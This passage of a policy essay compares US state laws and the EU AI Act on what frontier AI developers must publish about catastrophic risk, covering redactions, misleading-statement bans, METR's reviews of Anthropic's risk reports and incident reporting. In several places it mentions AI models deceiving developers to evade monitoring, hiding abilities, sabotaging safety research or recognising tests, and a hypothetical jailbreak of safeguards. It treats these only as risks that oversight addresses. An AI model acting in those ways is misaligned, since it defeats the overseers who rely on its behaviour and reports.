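These summaries are the most valuable part of both laws for the public because they are the only place where a company must publish anything about the danger of a particular model. The statutes don't specify how long or detailed a summary must be. They don't require test scores, the names of the tests or the names of the outside evaluators. Companies also don't have to disclose how much time the evaluators had, or whether they tested the version that customers will use. A developer that involved no outsiders can comply by saying so. California's law also encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice,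 a sentence that New York left out. Some companies voluntarily publish system cards that go far beyond the minimum.

The developer also has a say in when a new report is due, because its framework must explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". For example, a company could connect a released model to software that controls laboratory equipment, or relax a filter on biology questions for paying customers. Either change could raise the risk without altering the model's weights. If the framework counts only retraining as a modification, the company could argue that neither change requires a report. The Code leaves less room for this argument, because its examples of changes that may require an updated report to the AI Office include access to additional tools and more computing power when the model answers a question.

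### What Article 53 makes public

In Europe, Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, whether or not those models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to publish only one document, a summary of the content used for training. They must also draw up technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, and give information to downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own AI systems. They must have a copyright policy, but the article doesn't require them to publish it.

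The technical documentation would interest the public most. *Annex XI*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's list of what this documentation contains, includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computing used to train it. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also describe in detail its evaluations and their results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The computing figure would show whether a model exceeds the US threshold, but Article 53 gives the public no right to see it.

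Downstream firms can get more information about a model than the public can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give these firms the necessary documentation within 14 days of a request, unless there are legitimate reasons for delay. A company that builds hospital software on a model can therefore ask for an account of the model's limitations, but a patient at the hospital can't. The Code encourages providers to publish the documentation but doesn't require it.

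The training summary follows a template that the AI Office issued on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model. The second lists the data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped web material, user data and synthetic data. The third covers copyright restrictions on text and data mining, and the removal of illegal content.

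The form mainly serves people with claims over the data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that it will help copyright holders judge whether a provider respected the conditions for lawful data mining. The form is only slightly useful for judging catastrophic risk. A reader might learn that a model was trained on a large public collection of scientific papers. Research on dangerous viruses is mostly legal, so a provider that removed such papers as a safety measure has no obvious place to report this except as voluntary extra information.

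Providers were slow to comply with even this modest duty. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then. The Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026. The count may therefore reflect the grace period more than outright refusal, but it is still a reason to be cautious about relying on publication duties that nobody enforces.

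### The Code's reports and Measure 10.2

The AI Act imposes no general duty to publish a risk assessment. Any duty to give the European public that information comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The chapter centers on the Model Report, a document that signatories write before placing a model with systemic risk on the market.

The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. It must also describe the safeguards' limitations and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its full abilities are drawn out. From each relevant evaluation, the company must supply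 at least five random samples of what testers entered and how the model responded. Because the samples are random, the company can't send only its most reassuring transcripts.

The AI Office gets all this without redactions, unless national security laws require them. A company must generally update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove "sensitive commercial information" and material whose publication would make their safeguards less effective.

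The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the signatory decides first. A company could reason that it has assessed the risk itself, the AI Office has the full report, and publication would add nothing essential. A decent reply is that the Code tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Outside researchers regularly find flaws that a company's own staff missed, so some publication is nearly always necessary for a new and more capable model. This reply seems better as policy than as a reading of the text, because "necessary" is a stronger word than "helpful".

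Whichever reading prevails, the condition conflicts with a right to know because it calls for publication only when that helps manage risk.

The measure also exempts "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must raise no materially different risk scenario than a reference model, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known features that would make it more dangerous. This is sensible for a small, cheap version of a known model. But the reference model can be one that went on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore skip a public summary by pointing to an older model for which it never published one. The exemption is unlikely to cover the models that matter most, since those are more capable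 than any earlier model.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Measure 10.2 doesn't apply to companies that haven't signed, and they can comply with the Act without publishing anything about risk.

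Fewer companies will write Model Reports than the number of signatories suggests. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Several of the signatories are small firms with specialised products.

### Redaction and trade secrets

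Both US laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A company that blacks out a paragraph might add a note such as "how our filter recognises questions about toxins, withheld for public safety". The note is useful because readers learn that the filter exists and roughly what is missing, and a journalist can ask the company about it.

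However, a reader who thinks the company has hidden too much has no formal way to contest it. Neither statute creates an appeal, appoints anyone to review redactions, or requires the developer to file the full text with a public body. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's Act creates no private right to sue. An attorney general could argue that an over-redacted report isn't the "compliant document" the law requires, and the evidence should still exist because of the five-year rule. But the attorney general would need a reason to look, and the best reason might be in the redacted passage, which only the company can read and which it may destroy after five years. Neither law requires the company to publish a passage once the reason for hiding it has passed.

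The 1986 right-to-know Act is much tougher on secrecy. A company that withholds a chemical's name must still report the chemical's general class and give EPA the real name. It must also show, among other things, that it has taken reasonable steps to keep the name confidential, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals couldn't readily discover the name by analysing the product. Anyone can petition EPA to release the name, and the agency can penalise a company for a frivolous secrecy claim.

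Most of the trade-secret procedure in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which lets companies withhold a chemical's name, would also work for AI. The developer could file the full document with a state office, give the ground for each redaction, and defend the redaction if somebody petitions against it. A state could also give vetted biosecurity researchers access to redacted passages, much as the 1986 law gives health professionals access to withheld chemical names. Deciding what may be withheld is harder for AI, though, because a chemical's name is a single fact, while one sentence about a model's weaknesses might combine a security hazard, a commercial method and something embarrassing to the developer.

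The 1986 procedure would not solve a more basic problem, which is that a US developer may rarely need to redact anything. The statutes ask for summaries and descriptions of approaches, so a company can leave an inconvenient detail out of the first draft. It then has no redaction to mark or justify, and no unredacted version to keep. Redaction rules work when the law specifies what a document must contain, because readers can then see what is missing. Factories, for example, must report a quantity for each listed chemical, so a blank entry is obvious. When a summary could properly be one paragraph or fifty pages, readers can't tell what was left out.

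### How far the case for secrecy reaches

The security argument for withholding information is strongest for methods. If testers find a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, publishing it would let anyone use it. The same goes for a list of exactly which steps in making a pathogen the model explains well, or the layout of the systems that protect the model's weights. A sensible right to know would not require developers to publish any of this on release day.

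The security argument for withholding information is weaker for conclusions. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers questions about growing viruses better than most specialists. Someone planning an attack learns that the model may be useful, but anyone with an account could discover that by trying it. A serious objection is that comparable scores for every company's model would help an attacker choose the most capable one with the weakest safeguards. This is a reason to be careful about publishing precise figures on safeguards, but it hardly justifies hiding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which the public needs to know more than an attacker does. Many security reasons for withholding information are also temporary. For example, a company can usually describe a flaw once it has fixed it.

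Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. A rival could copy valuable training methods and data from a detailed enough report. Developers might also test less thoroughly if they had to publish every result, to avoid finding something embarrassing. But these reasons, too, mostly apply to how a company built its model. A competitor gains little from learning that a model failed a safety test, and if the company loses customers over the failure, it is because they learned something true about the product.

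European law protects commercial secrets at a different point, by requiring authorities to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain (AI Act, Article 78, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favours companies, because they can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. That argument is more convincing than the article's claim that authorities may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", since those words in Article 78 limit the data that authorities may request.

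The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs proceedings that may lead to fines, lets the Commission require a company to identify the passages it considers secret. This prevents a company from simply marking a whole file confidential. It doesn't help ordinary readers much, since the regulation's rules on access to the file are for the company under investigation.

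EU data protection law offers a better model. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't decide its own trade-secret claim when someone asks how the system reached its decision. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) uses the case in analyzing transparency under Article 53. The ruling concerned a person's right to an explanation of a decision about them, and Measure 10.2 gives readers no comparable right. A company that publishes a summary under the Code doesn't have to mark or justify what it removed.

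The American and European systems fail the openness test in different ways. American readers may see that something is missing, but no official automatically receives the full text. In Europe an official has the full text, but the public may not know what is missing, or that a report exists.

### Release day

Suppose a company subject to all these rules releases a new frontier model. The company's tests showed that the model solves practical problems in growing viruses better than nine out of ten specialists. Its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, but an outside team found a way around them in only two days. The company fixed that flaw before releasing the model.

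Under SB 53, a company might publish four sentences about a model's biological risk. It might report that it assessed the risk under its framework and that, with safeguards in place, the risk is below the level at which the framework would prevent release. It might add that one outside organisation took part in the testing, and that it strengthened its safeguards and reviewed them before release.

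All of this would be true. The Attorney General might call it too thin, or misleading because it leaves out how quickly the testers succeeded, but SB 53 doesn't specifically require the company to mention that. The table shows the minimum that each set of rules guarantees on release day.

| What a resident might want to know | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, for a Code signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
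| What the company counts as a dangerous level of biological capability | Its approach, in the framework | Details, in the framework | In a summary, if Measure 10.2 requires one |
| What the assessment found | In a summary | In a summary | In high-level terms, if Measure 10.2 requires it |
| Whether outsiders tested the model | The extent of their involvement | The extent of their involvement | Not guaranteed |
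| Scores, and how specialists compare | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | AI Office only |
| Examples of the model's answers | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | AI Office only |
| What the model can do without safeguards | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | AI Office only |
| What would make the company change its mind | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | AI Office only |
| What data the model trained on | Not under SB 53 | Not guaranteed | In the public training summary |

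A resident of Sacramento could learn that the company had looked for biological dangers and was satisfied with the result, but not that the model outperforms most specialists or that its safeguards had failed within two days. A resident of Albany would be in much the same position from 2027, but with a fuller account of how the company sets its thresholds. A resident of Brussels would be entitled only to the list of training sources if the company decided that Measure 10.2 didn't require a summary.

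Europeans can also read the documents that California's SB 53 requires, at least for companies and models above the American thresholds, because companies must publish them on their websites. The Code's publication rule matters most for developers below those thresholds.

None of the three residents is guaranteed any warning. The US laws let a company publish its report when it releases the model, so customers may already be using the model when outsiders first read about its risks. The AI Office may not have the test results that day either, because a company it considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. Until then, the AI Office has an interim version, which must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable but need not include the evaluation results.

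## Whether the published documents are complete and true

The company in the release-day example published four true sentences about its model's biological risk and left out the facts that mattered most. US law can punish a company for lying about such a risk, but it does much less about omissions.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. New York's rewritten Act has a similar ban. SB 53's ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so a misleading statement in a blog post or in testimony to a legislature could also violate it.

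The ban doesn't apply to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A chief scientist's claim that a model is harmless fails the first condition if she has read alarming test results, and the second if she sincerely believes the claim but hasn't read the results.

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. A court applying SB 53 would first have to decide whose judgement counts, because a biosecurity researcher may care about a test result that means nothing to most readers.

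The ban covers statements, so a company can't break it by staying silent. The US Supreme Court read a comparable securities rule the same way in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), holding that a half-truth can violate the rule but a pure omission can't. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth. California courts needn't follow that ruling when they interpret SB 53, but developers' lawyers will cite it.

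Suppose a company's tests show that its model raises novices' success rate at a difficult step in growing a virus from 10 to 40 percent. The company's head of policy then tells a legislative committee that the model gives "no meaningful help" with biological weapons. The company might argue that one laboratory step isn't a weapon, or that the head of policy hadn't seen the results. Both arguments are weak, because legislators would take "no meaningful help" as a description of what the tests found, and it is unreasonable to give them that assurance without checking. The statement is probably a violation. But only the company has the test results, so the ban works only if an employee speaks up or an investigator has some other reason to ask for them.

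Suppose a chief executive privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company's models will contribute to a catastrophe within ten years. The company can leave this belief out of its framework and transparency reports without breaking any rule. SB 53 requires the company to summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, and a chief executive's private opinion is not such an assessment. Neither US law requires a developer to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe, or its leaders to disclose their own estimates.

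An executive who is asked about the danger in an interview can change the subject without risking a violation. But if the executive replies, "I'm confident we have it under control," without believing it, that answer would be a violation under the reasoning used in securities cases, where courts can treat an opinion as false if the speaker doesn't hold it.

On the rights view, this is a serious gap, because the private opinion of someone who has seen all the test results is information about the hazard that the people exposed to it would want. But a duty to publish such opinions would be awkward, because a personal probability isn't a measurement and executives could adjust theirs to suit the audience. It would be more useful for a company to publish its official estimate with its reasoning. Anthropic already does something close to this when it rates a risk as "low" or "very low".

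### Whether liability makes executives say less

Some of the frankest warnings about AI come from the people who build it. A cautious lawyer who read SB 53 might advise them to stop giving these warnings, since the law can punish a misleading answer but not a refusal to answer. If executives took that advice, the public would know less about the risks than it did before the law passed.

I doubt warnings are at much risk. An attorney general is far more likely to pursue a company that understated a danger than one that overstated it, and the good-faith defence protects sincere mistakes in either direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower AI development in September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because it comes from one company, which supported the law.

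A company that wants to limit its liability will drift away from specific claims that could turn out to be false, such as "Our filter blocked 99.2 percent of dangerous requests in testing", and towards vague ones that can't, such as "we take biological risk extremely seriously". The remedy is to require specific facts, so that being vague also breaks a rule. The objection is therefore a better argument for stricter content rules than for dropping the ban on false statements.

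Many claims about catastrophic risk can't yet be shown to be false. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on those benchmarks. A company that calls its loss-of-control risk "low" is making a judgement that a prosecutor would find very hard to prove wrong.

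The ban has more force when the claim concerns a plain fact, such as whether a safeguard was switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the company had claimed during those months that the filters screened all use of its models, the claim would have been false, and the good-faith defence would have depended on what the company knew and had checked. No outsider could have noticed the gap by using the product, and the public learned of it because Anthropic put it in a report.

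### What the scorecards measure

Two scorecards published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, give a baseline. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop partly reflects a harder test and a different group. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and what happens once people use their models.

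For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade the safety practices of eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems much more capable than today's.

These scores are useful for comparing companies, but neither measures whether the disclosures are true. A company could score well on the transparency index by publishing a full account of a test it ran badly. The European count of training summaries by Blankvoort and colleagues has a similar limit, because they mainly found that hardly any existed. To judge whether a document is true, someone has to compare it with another document or with evidence inside the company.

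### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared two of OpenAI's published documents within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. It concluded that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

According to a February report in Fortune (2026), the allegation concerned the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are designed to stop the models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, but The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

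OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification, in the safety report released with the model, that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so on its reading the safeguards weren't required.

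OpenAI may have intended this reading when it wrote the framework. But it explained the reading in the document that accompanied the release, when it already knew which reading the model would satisfy. If the explanation changed the commitment, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If it only clarified the commitment, a company can write an unclear promise and settle its meaning later. The ambiguity also makes a claim of compliance easier to defend as reasonable under the ban on misleading statements, because the framework supports two readings.

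The case is still a modest success for publication. Without a leak or special access, The Midas Project read the framework and the safety report, saw an apparent conflict, and got a public explanation from OpenAI. It couldn't test OpenAI's factual premise, because outsiders can't judge a model's long-range autonomy just by reading documents.

Anthropic's critics also warn that the document that legally binds a company may not be the one its readers know. Anthropic is best known for its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it also has a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls the framework weaker and objects that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. It is fair for a company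 to want flexibility when the science changes every few months. However, SB 53's duty to comply applies to the compliance framework, so a reader who assumes that the law enforces the stronger policy may be relying on a promise that Anthropic can drop.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best evidence on whether a company's published account matches its private one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and saw material that the public didn't.

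Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

The argument rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. On misalignment, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden flaw that affects their behaviour generally, and it expects little harm from flaws that show up only in particular situations. Other claims cover safeguards, such as monitoring how staff and models use the systems internally, which Anthropic expects to catch much of what goes wrong. Anthropic also lists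 limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the same section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment.

On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they call "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report, which contains passages that Anthropic removed before publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change their conclusions.

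Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

The reason behind a risk rating matters as much as the rating. A risk that is low because the safeguards are strong may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason will weaken as they improve. Anthropic releases better models several times a year.

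Anthropic also withheld examples in the internal version that led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read all 186 public pages would therefore have been too confident in one of the safeguards on which the argument depends. Anthropic may have had good reason to remove the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But readers had no way to tell whether the missing material strengthened or weakened the argument.

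The October review also does not establish that the internal report was accurate, because the reviewers compared the company's private account with its public one without inspecting the underlying systems. When a company can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it allows, so a favourable published review is weaker evidence than it looks. The October review is more credible because it wasn't especially favourable.

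METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. The claim relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

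The August report covered the same subject again. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The wording of that section is the closest real example of a withheld belief. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading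 indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence matched the central estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower, so I don't think the sentence was a lie. But it stated as settled something the company privately considered uncertain, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If accused of breaking SB 53's ban, Anthropic could invoke the good-faith defence. It could also argue that the speed of its research isn't a catastrophic risk as the statute defines one, although the sentence came from a report about such risks. The defence would probably succeed, which shows how much a company can withhold without saying anything false.

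In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but found fault with the case for it. For someone who reads only public documents, this is mildly reassuring about the ratings but discouraging about the evidence and reasoning behind them. These results probably can't be extended to the rest of the industry, because they concern one company that invited the scrutiny, and a developer with more to hide would have less reason to let METR in.

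### What the evaluators may tell the public

An evaluator who sees secret material may not be free to publish it. Also on 5 November, METR published a separate study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

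METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

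A reader can argue about those numbers, but other evidence persuaded METR more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, since one common worry about AI is a faster race.

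METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is more than SB 53 guarantees for a company's own report, where a developer can leave a fact out of a summary without having to mark a redaction. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement and independence for much of the main conclusion.

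### What the laws require of outside evaluators

Neither US law requires an outside evaluation. Large developers only have to describe how they use third parties, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach, which New York and Illinois have followed, "trust but verify". They add that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". At present, the approach relies much more on trust than on verification.

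Europe's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. A company may skip outside testing for a "similarly safe or safer" model, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

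After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. This access could matter a good deal to the public, since outside researchers may publish what they find. The pre-release evaluations are less useful to ordinary readers because the evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, which only the AI Office receives in full. The company also chooses the evaluators and is the first to judge whether they are qualified.

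### Voluntary access in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

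OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so it depends less on the judgement of any one of them. Anthropic's gives a single team a broader view, which helps when evaluators don't yet know what to look for, because evaluators with an agreed scope could miss a problem just outside it.

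Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected that comparison when Amodei first made it. Gyges argues that METR is too small, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and isn't independent. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

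The complaint about authority seems correct to me. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access. METR also can't order Anthropic to change anything. The complaint about size is also fair, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about six months of one person's work.

The charge that METR isn't independent fits the record less well. METR has publicly called one Anthropic report inadequate, faulted the evidence in another, and suggested that the company may have passed a warning threshold without acknowledging it. Reviewers protecting friends would presumably have been gentler. Still, social ties could affect which questions evaluators think to ask, and the published reviews wouldn't show that.

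Finding evaluators with no ties may be impossible for now, because the few people who understand these systems well move between the same employers. Since working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, for example, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it suggests that rules about conflicts of interest, which the voluntary agreements leave to the parties, will matter more as outside evaluation becomes routine.

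### Evaluators assigned by the state

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's Governor Newsom signed laws in September 2026 creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. The governor's office described them as the country's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The registry doesn't have to be fully running until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Standards for auditors are useful, but they don't give auditors access to frontier developers.

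AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced on 7 December 2026, would amend SB 53 so that the state assigns embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, developers would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Bauer-Kahan argues that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that accountability can't depend on their willingness to share.

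Having the state assign evaluators would fix the main weakness of the voluntary agreements. An evaluator who doesn't owe the job to the company has less reason to soften criticism, and the company couldn't end the arrangement after a critical report. State assignment would also cover developers that have never invited outside evaluators, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

AB 1 would also change which developers are covered. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a start-up with rich investors and no sales could no longer avoid the heavier duties. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, as a catastrophic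 risk. It would then be harder for a company to argue that the ban on misleading statements does not cover what it says about the speed of its AI research.

Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and that the state's Attorney General is a sponsor, and a few OpenAI employees have praised it in a personal capacity. OpenAI had already said in August that SB 53 should go further, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That worry is somewhat reasonable for rules that small firms would have to follow, but less so for evaluators whom the state assigns only to the biggest spenders.

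AB 1's value to the public will depend on what the evaluators may publish. In her summary, Bauer-Kahan promises independent oversight, but not that the evaluators' findings will be public. If those findings went only to the state, officials could check a company's claims, but everyone else would still be relying on the company's own account. A sensible minimum would be for the bill to give evaluators the right METR had to disclose what they had to leave out and whether their conclusions depended on it.

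## What government receives in confidence

California and New York also make developers give the state information that the public has no right to see. All frontier developers must report certain incidents, and large ones must also summarise the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers send these reports and summaries to Cal OES in California, and will send them to the new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. In Europe, the AI Office collects reports of serious incidents.

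### Which incidents developers must report

The US laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

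Everything on this list except deception counts only if harm has already happened. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this requirement was one of the late changes that answered opponents' concerns. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report it until the theft had led to an injury and the developer had learned of the injury and connected it to the theft. California law is stricter about passwords and generally requires a company that loses its customers' unencrypted ones to tell them.

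SB 53's wording on catastrophic risk is unclear about scale. Suppose a model gives a group expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the group botches the release and kills three people. The developer could argue that no catastrophe materialised, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The better reading is that the risk was catastrophic when the attack began and that the three deaths are harm resulting from it. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, which favours this reading, but the developer would still have an argument for not reporting.

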